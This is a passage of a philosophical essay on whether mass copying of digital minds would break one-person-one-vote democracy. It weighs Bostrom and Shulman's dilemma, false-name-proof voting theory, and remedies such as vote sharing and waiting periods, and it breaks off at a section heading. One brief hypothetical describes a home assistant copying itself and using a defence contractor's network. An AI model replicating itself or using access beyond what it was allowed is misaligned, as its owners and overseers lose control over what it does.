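# Copying digital minds and one-person-one-vote democracy

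## What Bostrom and Shulman claim

A digital mind is a mind that runs on computer hardware. It might be an artificial intelligence or a brain emulation ("em" for short), which engineers would make by copying the working structure of a particular human brain into software. Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman think that digital minds would upset democracy if they ever held political rights, because software is cheap to duplicate. Bostrom is a philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford until it closed in 2024, and Shulman was a researcher there. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) claims that if someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support whatever cause their maker picks, "we must either modify one-person-one-vote democracy or regulate such creation".

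One person, one vote is the rule that every adult citizen has a vote and all votes weigh the same. The franchise is the right to vote, or the set of people who have it. Most democracies also try to have each representative represent roughly the same number of people, and the population counts they use often include people who cannot vote. The United States divides House of Representatives seats among the states by total population, including children and resident foreigners, so a growing state can gain seats even if none of the newcomers can vote.

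A copy is a second running mind that starts from the stored state of a first. It begins with the original's memories, loyalties and opinions, but the two then have separate experiences and may diverge. An original and all the copies descended from it form a lineage. A being that could also merge its copies back together at will, which the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls a fission-fusion monster, would be even harder to count. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) raise the question of whether an exact copy is a new person or the same person running twice in a footnote to *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, but leave it open.

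Shulman and Bostrom argue that a population of digital minds could grow as much in a fraction of one human lifetime as a human population would in several centuries. The number of digital minds depends on the supply of hardware, and manufacturers can keep adding hardware as long as its output covers the cost. A copy is also an adult from the start, whereas human reproduction takes nine months to produce what Shulman and Bostrom call "a drooling baby", who in most countries can't vote for another eighteen years.

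The claim depends largely on the word "reliably". Parents cannot count on their children's votes, but a maker of copies can watch how a mind behaves and duplicate only one whose loyalty is beyond doubt. Bostrom and Shulman add that copying an AI with non-indexical goals, meaning goals that make no reference to the agent who holds them, produces a population with identical motives. A hundred copies of a mind that wants a river cleaned all want the same thing, whereas copies of a mind that wants to be rich are rivals, because each wants the wealth for itself. Even these rivals would presumably vote together on some ballot questions, such as a tax on copies.

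The "must" in the claim depends on an unstated premise that nobody should be able to win an election by paying for the most voters. A society that accepted elections being won this way could keep equal voting and unlimited copying. The "either ... or" also allows a society to change the voting rule and limit copying at the same time. Refusing the vote to all digital minds is not a third option, because if some of them are persons and citizens, refusing them the vote already modifies the rule.

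*Propositions* includes the sentence in a list of problems that cheap reproduction brings on sooner or makes worse. A universal basic income would require limits on reproduction in the short run, whereas for humans it would require them only in the very long run. Firms and states that make minds for profit may lack the sympathies of parents, so the law would have to stop them from making minds whose lives would go badly. Elections are one case of Bostrom and Shulman's wider worry that, if nobody regulates reproduction, the values of existing governments and electorates will give way to those of whatever multiplies fastest.

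### The two papers

Both papers go back to 2020. On 1 December 2020, Gertler (2020) linked to draft 1.1 of *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* in a forum post of the same name, and Shulman and Bostrom had reached draft 1.8 by the end of the year. The final version, Shulman and Bostrom (2021), is a chapter in *Rethinking Moral Status*, an Oxford University Press collection.

*Propositions* has taken longer to publish. Bostrom and Shulman wrote a first draft in 2020, circulated draft 1.10 in 2022 and dated the current version, 1.21, to 2023. Bostrom's *Curriculum Vitae* places it in the 2025 volume of *The Cambridge Journal of Law, Politics, and Art*, but in August 2026 the list of papers on his website still had it as forthcoming there.

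The text is a long list of bullet points, which Bostrom and Shulman offer "very tentatively", warning that they are not ready to endorse them officially and that the list is not a full picture of their views. Bostrom later told readers of LessWrong, an online forum on rationality and AI, that it was "the wreckage of an abandoned book project". The two had got bogged down and other work had come up, so they decided to publish the working outline and stop there. As a result, the sentence about voting comes with almost no argument. The argument is in *Sharing the World*, which covers the same ground in continuous prose, though it is mainly about the claim of digital minds on resources and gives politics only a few paragraphs.

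### From moral status to political control

A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake. The argument begins from the possibility that some digital minds have as much moral status as humans do. Many writers include moral status, or something close to it, in their definition of a digital mind. Parrack's 2026 reading guide, *Digital Minds*, applies the term to artificial systems, including emulations, that could matter morally for their own sake. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) reserve it for computer systems capable of subjective experience. They asked 67 experts how likely it is that such systems are possible in principle, and the median answer was 90%. People who study digital minds may be more inclined than most to believe in them, and something possible in principle may never happen. But the argument is conditional, and the figure is enough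 to show that informed people take its condition seriously.

Bostrom and Shulman themselves hold that a sufficiently faithful emulation of a human brain would be conscious, and that some AIs built on quite different lines could be. They then put forward two principles, which they take from earlier work by Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky:

- **Substrate non-discrimination.** Take two beings with the same functionality and the same conscious experience. If the only difference between them is the material they run on, they have the same moral status.
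- **Ontogeny non-discrimination.** Take two beings alike in the same two respects. If the only difference is how they came into existence, they again have the same moral status.

The ontogeny principle matters most for voting because it rules out giving a mind lower status for being a copy. Under this principle, someone who accepts that an emulated human matters as much as a biological one must also accept that the thousand duplicates it made last week matter as much. Each has the same status as the original, even if the original had a childhood and the duplicate began in a data centre.

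Both principles cover only beings that match in functionality and experience, so they apply straightforwardly to an emulation and the person it came from, and to a copy and its original. They don't settle the status of an AI whose mind resembles nobody's. Shulman and Bostrom warn against applying them carelessly in such cases, because some digital minds would differ from each other more than a human mind differs from a cat's. *Propositions* also notes two possible exceptions. Mary Ann Warren holds that a being's relationships can raise its moral status, as with pets and human babies. Shelly Kagan gives weight to what a being could easily have been. On either view, two beings with identical inner lives might differ in moral status.

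The next step, from moral status to political power, is less secure than the previous one. Moral status alone does not confer a vote, since a tourist has as much of it as a citizen. Shulman and Bostrom rely instead on commitments that democracies already profess, including political equality and the freedom to reproduce. If a society keeps both commitments and admits digital minds as members, the minds that copy themselves most become "an enormous supermajority of the population", and democratic principles entitle them to control the state, including its welfare payments and its system of property. Copying also creates a problem for a basic income. If every digital mind has an equal claim to it, the equal payment falls below what a human needs to survive.

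One could break the chain by reserving political power for humans. Shulman and Bostrom consider several defences of this privilege. Humans might claim it as the stronger party to a bargain, or a community might be entitled to favour its own members, as states now favour their citizens over poorer foreigners. Shulman and Bostrom mainly reply with a warning that people have used similar arguments to justify oppressing other humans, and that anyone who uses them again has to explain how the new case differs from a doctrine of racial supremacy. The appeal to community also would not exclude digital minds that already work among us as administrators, advisers or factory workers. Yet later in the paper, the two authors call some protection of human property and social position defensible as a practical compromise under moral uncertainty.

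### Equal status without equal treatment

Bostrom and Shulman deny that the non-discrimination principles require identical treatment. If the principles did, both remedies in the claim would be unjust, and the dilemma would have no acceptable way out. A doctor with only one dose of a life-saving drug may give it to the younger of two patients with the same moral status, because the younger stands to gain more years from it. Parents owe their own children things that they do not owe other people's children. Someone who makes a promise to one individual does not owe the same thing to another just like them.

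Two of Bostrom and Shulman's examples concern copying. Digital minds may need different rules on reproduction from otherwise equivalent biological minds, because they are so much easier to duplicate. And if someone illegally mass-produces copies, the law might limit the copies' political power to remove the incentive for making them and to contain the damage. They draw a parallel with campaign finance law, which in some countries restricts how billionaires and corporations may spend money on political speech, because a freedom designed for people of ordinary means works differently for someone with vastly more money.

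A regime prejudiced against digital minds could misuse this reasoning, since it could always cite a practical reason for restricting them. Shulman and Bostrom therefore propose asking whether we would endorse the same measure for non-digital beings in analogous circumstances. They imagine humans who could pour garden debris into a biochemical reactor and have a baby every few minutes. Societies would surely restrict the practice, perhaps with bonds or permits for would-be parents, because otherwise a few irresponsible people could bankrupt any welfare system. They then imagine humans who could spawn exact duplicates of themselves. They expect that societies would change their constitutions so that elections were not decided by who could afford "the largest number of voting-clones"; the creator might have to share a single vote with the duplicates. If such rules would be acceptable for humans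 with these powers, they conclude, similar rules may be acceptable for digital minds that have them.

The test is good but limited. It ties each rule to the capacity for rapid duplication, and such a rule can apply to both biological and silicon-based minds. A ban on voting by anything made of silicon fails the test.

The argument is weakest where it moves from what people would do to what they would be right to do. Human societies would very likely restrict self-duplication, but societies have restricted many things unjustly, and Bostrom and Shulman's conclusion needs "acceptable" to mean more than "likely to pass". The restriction also calls for more suspicion in the case that worries them than in the thought experiment, where people who can duplicate themselves legislate for themselves, because at least at first, humans who cannot copy themselves would be legislating for minds that can.

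Bostrom and Shulman's own example of illegal copies is a hard case for the test, because the copy's maker broke the law and the copy did not. Many legal systems once barred children born outside marriage from inheriting, partly to discourage the parents, and most have since dropped this as unfair to the child. A defender of Bostrom and Shulman could answer that these children's inheritances never threatened to decide an election, and that the size of the threat justifies the burden on the copy. That may be right, but then the argument depends on the size of the threat, and the analogy with humans adds little.

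### Earlier statements of the dilemma

Shulman and Bostrom cite a law article, Ryan Calo's *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw* (2015), in their sentence about political control. Calo was writing about drones and driverless cars, and doubted that AI would approximate human intelligence in the foreseeable future. Calo complained that scholars who did write about conscious machines would pick one manageable question and ignore the rest, which Calo called cheating. Calo used the "Copy or Vote Paradox" to show what they were missing.

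The story builds on a scenario by the legal scholar James Boyle, in which an artificial intelligence announces that it is self-aware and nobody can discredit the claim. Boyle asked whether we could then shut it down. Calo supposes that the machine has read *Skinner v. Oklahoma*, the 1942 case in which the US Supreme Court struck down a law for sterilising repeat offenders and called procreation "one of the basic civil rights of man". The machine claims that right, and the only way it knows to procreate is to copy itself. Its copies hold that they should count towards representation in Congress, and in time they demand a route to the vote. If beings that can copy themselves without limit had both the right to copy and the right to take part in democracy, they would overwhelm the system of government, so Calo asks which right we should take away.

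*Propositions* offers the same two remedies, but Calo presents each as the loss of a fundamental right, while Bostrom and Shulman write of modifying and regulating. Their wording leaves room for partial measures, and *Skinner* gives such measures some support. That case concerned a state that proposed to end a man's ability to have children entirely, so a court could follow it and still let a state stop a digital mind from making its ten-thousandth copy.

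In 2013, two years before Calo's article, a LessWrong post titled *Ideas wanted* announced that the Future of Humanity Institute would analyse the fate of democracy in a world of ems (copyable emulations), and invited suggestions. The scenario came from the economist Robin Hanson, who had worked out what an em economy might look like. The post listed nine features that people attribute to democracy, including legitimacy, stability, equal votes and a check on groups that would otherwise hold power indefinitely, and raised the question of which of them could and should survive among ems.

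Several replies proposed remedies that later writers took up, including splitting a vote between an original and its copy. Another commenter expected both branches of the dilemma to end badly. If every running copy had a vote, this person argued, the state would have to license copying, which would produce either a huge majority of unlicensed copies who could not vote or an illegal underworld of them that the government brutally repressed. The commenter compared this to copyright, which legally limits the spread of software, and suggested imagining the same law applied to sentient beings.

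## How copying defeats equal voting

Parents create new voters by having children, but democracies don't treat this as a way to rig elections, because it wouldn't work. Children take a lot of time and money to raise, can't vote for eighteen years, and may then support a different party from their parents. These obstacles would be much weaker for someone copying a digital mind, if they existed at all.

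### What holds human parents back

Eric Schwitzgebel lists several limits on human reproduction in *New in Draft*, an excerpt from *Strange Intelligence* (Schwitzgebel, 2026), a draft paper on AI persons whose lives would be very unlike human ones. Pregnancy is a burden, raising babies takes a lot of expensive work, and a baby can't have a baby of its own for at least fifteen years. This delay matters most for growth, since a digital copy could make more copies immediately. Schwitzgebel notes that if every AI person split in two once a year, their number could grow a thousandfold in a decade. A human population that doubled every twenty-five years would take 250 years to grow as much.

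Children also can't be relied on to vote as their parents want. They usually have two parents, who may disagree, and they spend years among teachers and friends who have their own opinions. Buying adults' votes is hardly more reliable, because a secret ballot stops the buyer from checking how anyone voted. Someone who copies a digital mind can check the original first, and Bostrom and Shulman point out that the copies then provide a lot of data for predicting what they will all do.

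The maker's opponents could use this data too. Bostrom and Shulman warn that exact copies would let an attacker experiment on one mind to find its psychological weaknesses, then exploit them in every copy. A rival campaign that obtained one copy could test arguments on it until one worked, then put that argument to all the others. A bloc of copies might therefore be very predictable and still defect all at once.

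Childhood also gives other people time to react. If a movement told its members to have ten children each, the rest of the country would have eighteen years, and several general elections, to respond. There is no such delay with a digital mind that is already an adult when someone switches it on. Such a mind also skips the years in which other people might have changed its opinions, so its vote is easier to predict.

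### A worked election

The figures in this example are invented. In an election with 150 million votes, candidate A beats candidate B by 51% to 49%, or 76.5 million votes to 73.5 million. A backer of B who adds 3,000,001 loyal copies to the electorate reverses the result by one vote. If it costs $100 to run each copy through the legal qualifying period, reversing the result costs about $300 million.

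Copying can work even if some copies vote for A. If 90% of them vote for B and the other 10% vote for A, every ten copies add eight votes to B's margin, so the backer needs about 3.75 million copies and $375 million. If only half of them vote for B, no number of copies is enough.

The price is the least certain of these figures. In *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, David Mathers complains that Shulman and Bostrom give little evidence, beyond the falling cost of hardware, for their claim that digital minds will plausibly be cheaper to keep than humans. At $10,000 a copy, the same election would cost $30 billion, which few people could pay. But the price could also be lower than $100. Schwitzgebel notes that someone who wants many duplicates might save money by running them at a tenth or a hundredth of normal speed, and under one person, one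 vote a slow voter counts as much as a fast one. Copies could also cover their own costs by working. Shulman and Bostrom consider an economy in which producers keep making digital minds until wages barely cover the cost of one more, and in that economy an extra voter with a job would cost the campaign nothing.

A's backers can buy copies as well. A's majority among the human voters is then equivalent to a $300 million spending advantage, and B's side wins if it outspends A's by more than that. If each side had $10 billion to spend, that advantage would be 3% of either budget. Shulman and Bostrom's worry that contests would go to whoever can afford the most copies therefore applies to every close election, and to many that aren't close. Rich donors already spend heavily on campaigns, but most of that money goes on trying to persuade people who can say no, whereas a donor who buys loyal copies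 doesn't have to persuade anybody.

Schwitzgebel tells a similar story about a wealthy "Robo-Elon", who creates a million AI duplicates just in time to register for the November elections. The authorities could refuse to register the duplicates, but Schwitzgebel uses the example of Shriya, an AI person who duplicates herself, to show why this is uncomfortable. If Shriya deserves rights, her duplicate seems to deserve them too, and without citizenship and a vote the duplicate is not fully Shriya's equal. A waiting period for new voters would only delay the problem, because the duplicates would eventually qualify.

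### Seats, taxes and property law

Robo-Elon could also create the million duplicates the day before the census. The US House of Representatives has 435 seats, and after the 2020 census each seat represented about 760,000 people on average. A million extra residents would therefore give the state that housed them one more seat, perhaps two, taken from other states.

This is easier than buying an election, because the copies don't have to be loyal or have the right to vote. As in Calo's paradox, they only have to be counted in the census. The state's existing voters then choose the extra representative. A state could gain power just by attracting data centres, and a company could choose which state to favour.

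The duplicates could also claim public money without being a majority. Schwitzgebel imagines them applying for healthcare subsidies, unemployment benefits and places at community college. The government could cause chaos by accepting every application, but refusing them would mean treating the duplicates worse than they seem to deserve.

If copies formed a majority, they could set the budget. Suppose that running a copy costs $100 a year and the majority votes to pay every citizen $200 a year. Each copy could then support itself and pay for one more, so taxpayers would finance the growth of the majority that taxes them. The same majority could rewrite property law, including the rules on who owns the hardware and who may make copies. Shulman and Bostrom think competition from digital minds could push wages below what a human needs to live on. If that happened, humans would depend on their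 property and on transfers, both of which the legislature controls.

Mathers thinks Shulman and Bostrom overstate the threat to a basic income. They warn that an equal payment would shrink, and that sharing out the money by how much good it does would favour digital minds, since the sum that keeps a human alive for a day might keep a digital mind running for a year. Mathers replies that treating people without discrimination doesn't require paying them all the same. Many countries pay disabled people benefits that others don't get, and few people call this unfair, so a state could pay humans more because they need more. This seems right about what would be fair, but a legislature elected by copies would still have to agree to the higher payment.

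Mathers also accuses Shulman and Bostrom of confusing large numbers with strong individual claims. They define a super-beneficiary as a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being, and they list fast reproduction as the first way to become one. But the existence of a million copies of a mind does not show that they get more out of a dollar than a human does, either individually or together. Mathers allows that Shulman and Bostrom may just have put the passage in the wrong part of the paper. The objection weakens their case about resources, but not their case about voting. Under equal voting, each vote counts the same however much the voter stands to gain, so copies with ordinary claims would win by numbers alone.

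### Counting the voters

The worked election assumes that officials can count the copies. Schwitzgebel's 2015 example of a fission-fusion monster shows how this could fail. The monster splits into a million individuals, each of whom claims a vote and a cookie from the dole. They then merge back into one individual, who remembers all million lives and has had all the cookies. Equal rights presuppose a definite number of people who stay separate, but the number of individuals here depends on which day they are counted.

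Merging would also make it easier to copy oneself for votes. Someone who makes three million ordinary copies for an election has to support three million people afterwards, and deleting them looks like mass killing. A mind that can merge with its copies only has to reunite with them, and arguably nobody has died.

Even copies that stay separate may not add separate opinions. Schwitzgebel discusses Robin Hanson's idea that someone facing a hard decision could create a thousand duplicates and give them time to think. If nine hundred reach the same conclusion, the original would probably have reached it too. Their agreement gives the person deciding good evidence about a single judgement, but an election would count it as nine hundred votes.

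Today's AI systems make minds hard to count even without merging. A company trains a model, which is essentially a very large set of numbers, and runs it on many chips to hold many conversations. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) compares several candidates for the individual in such a system. The model itself is an odd candidate, partly because it doesn't change during a conversation. A particular piece of hardware running the model does change, but a conversation can move between machines, so several individuals would take turns in the same conversation. Another candidate is the model as it runs in one conversation, on whatever hardware. This avoids that problem, but some services switch models partway through, so one chat might contain several minds. The philosopher David Chalmers prefers an individual that lasts for the whole conversation, even if it is spread over different machines and models.

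Shiller (2025), in *How many digital minds can dance on the streaming multiprocessors*, adds that chips often interweave the computations for many chats. Someone might be sure that one of these computations would be conscious if it ran alone, but unsure whether it is conscious when it is interwoven with the others.

If such systems ever had votes, the choice of unit would determine who could multiply them. If each model had one vote, a company could gain votes by training slightly different versions. If each machine had one, the owner of a data centre could buy more machines or divide the work among smaller ones. If each conversation had one, any user could add a voter by opening a new chat. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) describes how to avoid the question of identity by measuring the total amount of computation instead of counting individuals. That may be useful for estimating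 how much digital thinking goes on, but if votes were allocated in proportion to computation, people could still gain votes by buying hardware.

Lawyers have a similar counting problem with liability. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a home assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up an internet connection. The copies work with AIs from other companies, and three months later the FBI comes to the house because the household has been using a defence contractor's network. It is unclear whether one assistant, eighteen, or some larger group was responsible. They argue that an AI's goals are not reliably tied to a model, an instance or a thread. They propose a new kind of company, owned by humans and run by AIs, whose managers would have good reason to share control only with AIs that had the same goals. A court might then know whom to fine, but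 an election office still couldn't use these companies to count voters, since one owner could presumably set up many of them.

The difficulty of counting digital minds depends on how engineers build them. Schwitzgebel notes that much of the difficulty with current language models comes from many processors each handling many conversations at once. A brain emulation that ran on its own computer, or an AI person with a robot body, would be easier to count. Schwitzgebel's *AI and Democracy* (2024) raises a harder case, in which many AIs do some of their thinking jointly on a central server and the rest separately.

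One option is to let the minds' own attitudes determine whether copies count as one person or several. Schwitzgebel reports Dung and Register's suggestion that some puzzles of identity might go away if we looked at which beings a mind is concerned about as itself. Schwitzgebel has some sympathy for this, but objects that a very self-sacrificing mind might show too little concern for itself, that a deluded one might be concerned about a coffee mug as itself, and that such concern comes in degrees. Elections would add another problem, because a maker who wanted more votes could design copies that each regarded itself as a separate person.

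The writer Zack Davis thinks that *Propositions* does not take this sort of strangeness seriously enough. The list reads to Davis like an attempt to adapt the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to circumstances in which its underlying concepts will no longer apply. Davis imagines a Senate campaign that trains propaganda AIs to argue with voters online. The candidate loses, but the AIs keep posting. Davis thinks the problem is that people built minds to want something that nobody now wants them to do, and that asking whether the AIs have freedom of speech misses this. For a mind shaped entirely by the task of posting, silence might be more like being unable to breathe than like being censored. Bostrom replied that reasoning by analogy probably works poorly here, but that reasoning from first principles might be just as prone to error.

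The same doubt applies to votes as to posts. If a maker designs a mind to support a cause, its ballot may express its own interests or just carry out the maker's instructions, and we can't tell which from the human idea of a voter. But this doubt supports Bostrom and Shulman's diagnosis as much as it weakens it, because they already say, about voting, that a human institution will stop working. Davis's objection is stronger against remedies that keep the voter as the basic unit and only adjust the numbers.

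### Elections in which one voter can use many names

Computer scientists and economists have studied a related problem, in which one person votes many times under false names, as anyone with several e-mail addresses can do in an online poll. They asked whether a better voting rule could remove the reason to vote more than once, though their papers are not about digital minds.

Under majority rule, a voter can change the result by voting under several names. *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations* (Conitzer and Yokoo, 2010) gives the example of one voter who prefers A and two who prefer B. The first voter can make A win by inventing two more names and voting under all three.

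Conitzer (2007), in *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, worked out every rule, including rules that use chance, that satisfies three conditions:

- **Neutrality.** The rule treats all the alternatives alike.
- **Participation.** No voter ever does better by staying at home.
- **False-name-proofness.** No voter ever gains by casting extra votes, whether or not they match the first.

All such rules have the same form. With some fixed probability, the rule picks an alternative at random, regardless of the votes. Otherwise, it draws two alternatives at random. If every voter prefers the same one, it wins, and if they disagree, a fair coin toss decides. With only two candidates, the best such rule elects a candidate who gets every vote and tosses a coin in all other cases. Conitzer and Yokoo note that 100 votes against 1 would still lead to a coin toss, and in the invented election so would 149,999,999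 against 1.

*On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (Bonifacio and Fioravanti, 2025) comes closer to the case of loyal copies, because it rules out only gains from repeating one's own ballot. In the main step of the proof, a voter adds a duplicate ballot. The voter can't prefer the new result to the old one, by false-name-proofness, and a voter with the same preferences can't prefer the old result to the new one, by participation. Voters in this model are never indifferent between two different results, so the two results must be the same. The outcome can therefore depend only on which opinions appear among the ballots, not on how many people hold them.

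So no neutral rule can meet this requirement without using chance. If both candidates have some support, swapping their names on every ballot leaves the same two opinions, so the same candidate has to win. But neutrality requires the winner to change. A society could give up neutrality, for instance by keeping the status quo unless everyone votes to change it, but then a single voter could block any reform.

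The result is less bleak if extra votes cost something. Wagman and Conitzer (2008), in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, give each voter one free vote and charge *c* for each further one, where *c* is a fraction of what winning is worth to the voter. As long as both candidates have at least one vote, the best rule for two candidates gives the leader this chance of winning:

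min {1, ½ + *c* × (the leader's margin in votes)}

An extra vote raises a candidate's chances by at most *c*, so it is never worth more than it costs. Wagman and Conitzer prove that as the electorate grows, the probability that this rule elects the true majority's choice approaches 1, because very close results become rare. If victory in the invented election is worth $1 billion to B's backer and each copy costs $100, *c* is one ten-millionth. A's lead of three million votes would give A an 80% chance of winning, and A would need a lead of five million to be certain of winning.

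This protection largely fails when people share the cost. Wagman and Conitzer also found the best rule that groups cannot exploit by pooling their money. If *c* is 0.1 and each voter has between a one-third and a two-thirds chance of preferring A, then in very large electorates the rule elects the wrong candidate at least 40% of the time. If *c* is 0.01, the figure is 49%, barely better than a coin toss. Pooling is plausible in the invented election, where B's 73.5 million human voters could pay for all the copies with about four dollars each.

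The analogy between false names and copies fails on a moral point, because a copy may be a person. A rule that gives duplicate ballots no effect does nobody an injustice when the duplicates are cast under false names, but it would deprive a copy who is a person of any say. The theorems also depend on there being a fact about who the true majority is. Wagman and Conitzer define it as the side that would win if every agent voted exactly once. This makes sense when one agent uses several names, but with copies, people dispute whether there is one agent or three million.

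For the same reason, identity checks can stop people from using false names to vote more than once, but they can't stop copies from each casting a vote. Ford (2020), in *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy*, proposes "pseudonym parties", where people gather in person and each receives one anonymous token to vote with online. The scheme relies on each person having only one body, which can be in only one place at a time. Someone with a thousand e-mail addresses could still collect only one token. But if three million copies had robot bodies, and the organisers admitted digital minds, each copy could turn up and honestly collect a token.

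## Changing who votes and how much a vote counts

If three million copies can each honestly collect a voting token, stricter identity checks won't protect an election. A society that wants to allow unlimited copying has to change what a token is worth or who can collect one. Most proposals for doing this would make it harder to buy an election with copies, but nearly all are unfair to somebody.

### Sharing one vote

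Under vote sharing, a mind and its copies divide one vote, so copying adds no voting power. Shulman and Bostrom mention this only briefly, as a rule that humans might adopt if they could duplicate themselves. A commenter in the 2013 LessWrong discussion of ems had already worked it out as a kind of conservation law, in which everyone who has a vote today keeps it and anyone who makes a copy splits their voting power with the copy. If copies start out with the original's opinions, the balance between the parties shifts only when someone's opinions change.

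In the invented election, B's backer needed 3,000,001 extra votes. If a voter and all their copies share one vote, making that many copies of a loyal voter adds no votes and wastes the backer's $300 million. The theorems about false names don't rule out a shared vote, because they concern elections where officials can't tell which ballots come from the same source. But officials would need a reliable record of who copied whom, and a secret copy that registered as a new mind would get a whole vote.

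How the lineage divides its vote also matters. Suppose that Shriya, the AI person in Schwitzgebel's example, makes a copy, Shriya-2, who later makes Shriya-3. If each copier splits her vote evenly with her copy, Shriya has 1/2 and the other two have 1/4 each. If the lineage shares the vote equally, each has 1/3. Equal shares look fairer, but Shriya-2 then reduces Shriya's share from 1/2 to 1/3 by making a copy without asking her.

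This is worse if a person and her copy disagree. Suppose that Shriya supports A, Shriya-2 supports B, and Shriya-2 makes 98 copies who agree with her. Under equal sharing, 99% of the lineage's vote goes to B. Under halving, Shriya keeps her half however many copies Shriya-2 makes. Equal sharing stops a lineage from gaining votes by copying, but a member can still copy herself to gain a larger share of her lineage's vote for her side. This matters little in a single lineage, which has only one vote, but a party could do the same in every lineage where it had a supporter.

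Halving the vote with each copy avoids this but makes votes depend on birth order. If Shriya makes ten copies one after another, the first gets 1/2 of a vote, while the tenth and Shriya herself each end up with 1/1,024. If she makes all ten at once and they split her vote evenly, each of the eleven gets 1/11. A lineage could instead cast its vote as a block, but then a majority of its members would control the whole vote, and each side in a disagreement would have a reason to make more copies.

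Supporters of making copies share a vote can argue that our sense of fairness evolved in small groups, where equal treatment helped people cooperate and nobody could duplicate themselves. Identical twins are the closest case, and nobody thinks they should share a vote, but people can't produce twins in large enough numbers to win an election. Our intuitions may therefore not settle what copies are owed, which leaves a society free to pick a rule that works. On this view, each person gets one vote, at birth or with citizenship, and keeps it. An emulation inherits the vote if the scan destroys the original brain, and shares it if the original person survives.

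Some versions of this defence also divide moral weight, so that a thousand copies together matter as much as one person. That is much harder to accept, because Bostrom and Shulman hold that, other things being equal, two runs of the same program produce twice as much conscious experience as one. This suggests that pain felt by a thousand copies is a thousand times as bad as the same pain felt by one. Copies can share a vote without dividing their moral weight, since a vote gives someone a little control over other people, and a person can have less of that control without mattering less.

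The main problem with making copies share one vote is that they grow apart. In *New in Draft*, Shriya might work as a scientist while Shriya-2 stays at home with their baby. Twenty years later they could want different things from a government, but each would still have only half a vote. With a thousand copies, each would have a thousandth of a vote, which is close to having none. The reason for making copies share was that they would only repeat one person's opinion, and that reason no longer holds if their opinions differ.

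A society could restore full votes to copies once they had diverged enough. But makers would then design copies that differed in whatever officials measured but still voted the same way. If officials tested for political differences instead, the government would be deciding what new voters had to think. A participant in the 2013 discussion objected that the government might as well abolish voting and set the policy itself.

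Bostrom and Shulman offer some support for having copies share a vote in a passage about related AI instances. The law holds people responsible for what they did decades ago, however much they have changed since. Two copies may be more alike than one human at 20 and at 70, so Bostrom and Shulman think that they may share collective rights and responsibilities. They give the examples of intellectual property and reputation, where the copies would often gain or lose together. The comparison fits votes less well, because copies who disagree would have to share a ballot on the same day, which a person never has to do with her younger self.

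Vote sharing also doesn't work for a mind that isn't a copy of anyone. A mind designed from scratch would have no parent whose vote it could share. If it got a full vote, B's backer could order three million slightly different designs. If it had to share its maker's vote, a mind made by a company would get none, because companies can't vote. Schwitzgebel points out that there may be no clear line between copying and having a child. For example, parents might choose an adolescent-equivalent model from a library and add some variation of their own. Makers would have an incentive to build minds just beyond any legal cut-off, so vote sharing can't protect elections unless something also limits the creation of new minds.

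Another suggestion from 2013 was to replace elected leaders with a composite mind. Everyone would contribute some of their memories, such as being poor or losing a child, and whoever assembled the mind would merge the duplicates. A copy would add nothing until it had experiences the original had not, which deals with divergence better than fractions of a vote do. But humans have similar experiences too. If ten million people contributed memories of poverty, merging them could leave the composite mind with little idea of how common poverty was.

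### Waiting periods

A waiting period gives copies a full vote after a delay. Schwitzgebel considers seven years, a typical wait before immigrants can apply for citizenship, because eighteen years seems excessive for minds that are already mature. He still thinks chaos is possible after a few election cycles. If a copy costs $100 a year to run, a seven-year wait raises the cost of B's victory to $2.1 billion, unless the copies earn enough to cover their running costs. The wait also gives other people time to notice and respond, as childhood does.

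The seven-year waiting period works badly in a population that keeps growing. If every digital mind copied itself once a year and none died, the number of digital voters would double every year, as the population did, but seven years behind it. Only one in 128 of these adults would have a vote at any time, yet digital voters would still take over the electorate.

Officials would also have to decide whether to measure the seven-year wait in calendar time or in the mind's subjective time. Under calendar time, a mind running at a hundredth of human speed would experience the wait as less than four weeks, so it could vote with almost no experience of its own. A mind running a hundred times faster than a human would wait for 700 subjective years.

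### Weighting votes by speed or by doubt

Schwitzgebel asks whether a mind that runs at a tenth of normal speed, and so has a tenth of the experiences in a year, should get a tenth of a vote. Similarly, it could be argued that fast minds should get more, since a four-year term of government would last forty subjective years for a mind running at ten times human speed. Weighting by speed would at least stop people from saving money by running many slow voters, because a hundred copies at a hundredth of normal speed would have one vote between them.

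But speed costs money, so rich people could still buy votes. Shulman and Bostrom think it likely that humanlike digital minds could run at least thousands of times faster than humans, given enough hardware. Under this rule, one such mind could outvote a small town. A mind that could change its own speed might also speed up just before an election.

Schwitzgebel's *Debatable AI Persons* considers a different weight, for cases where nobody knows whether an AI system is a person. If the evidence supports a 15% chance that a system called Billy is one, Billy might get 15% of a vote. B's backer would then need about 20 million Billies, at a cost of $2 billion, so the discount makes buying the election more expensive but doesn't prevent it. Schwitzgebel adds that the percentage would be hard to justify and agree on. Politicians would also have an interest in the estimate, since changing it could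 change who won.

The weight is also wrong whether or not the Billies are persons. If they are, each has less than a sixth of the vote it deserves, and if they aren't, 20 million machines have decided an election. The rule also doesn't help with a faithful emulation that everyone agrees is a person, because its weight would be close to a full vote.

### Illegal copies

Bostrom and Shulman's proposal to limit the political power of illegal copies doesn't restrict legal copies, so another law has to set how many copies are legal. It also burdens the copies for something their maker did, which is hard to defend unless penalties on the maker would fail. Those penalties might fail, since losing one vote would hardly deter someone who gains three million by copying. Fines and prison might deter some makers, but Bostrom and Shulman warn that individual punishment may not deter minds willing to sacrifice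 themselves for a shared goal.

A proposal in the 2013 discussion put more of the burden on the maker, whose legal rights, including property, would all pass to the illegal copy. Another participant replied that a hundred copies would each get a hundredth of a vote and a hundredth of the property, which might be too little to live on. A mind about to duplicate itself also may not care which of the two resulting minds has the rights.

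For voting alone, this transfer seems better than leaving the copies with no vote. Illegal copies would divide their maker's single vote, so the maker would gain no power, and the copies would be about as well off as legal copies under vote sharing. The transfer fails if the maker is a company or a foreign government, which has no vote to transfer. Society then has to choose between giving the copies no vote and letting the scheme succeed.

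### Keeping the vote for humans

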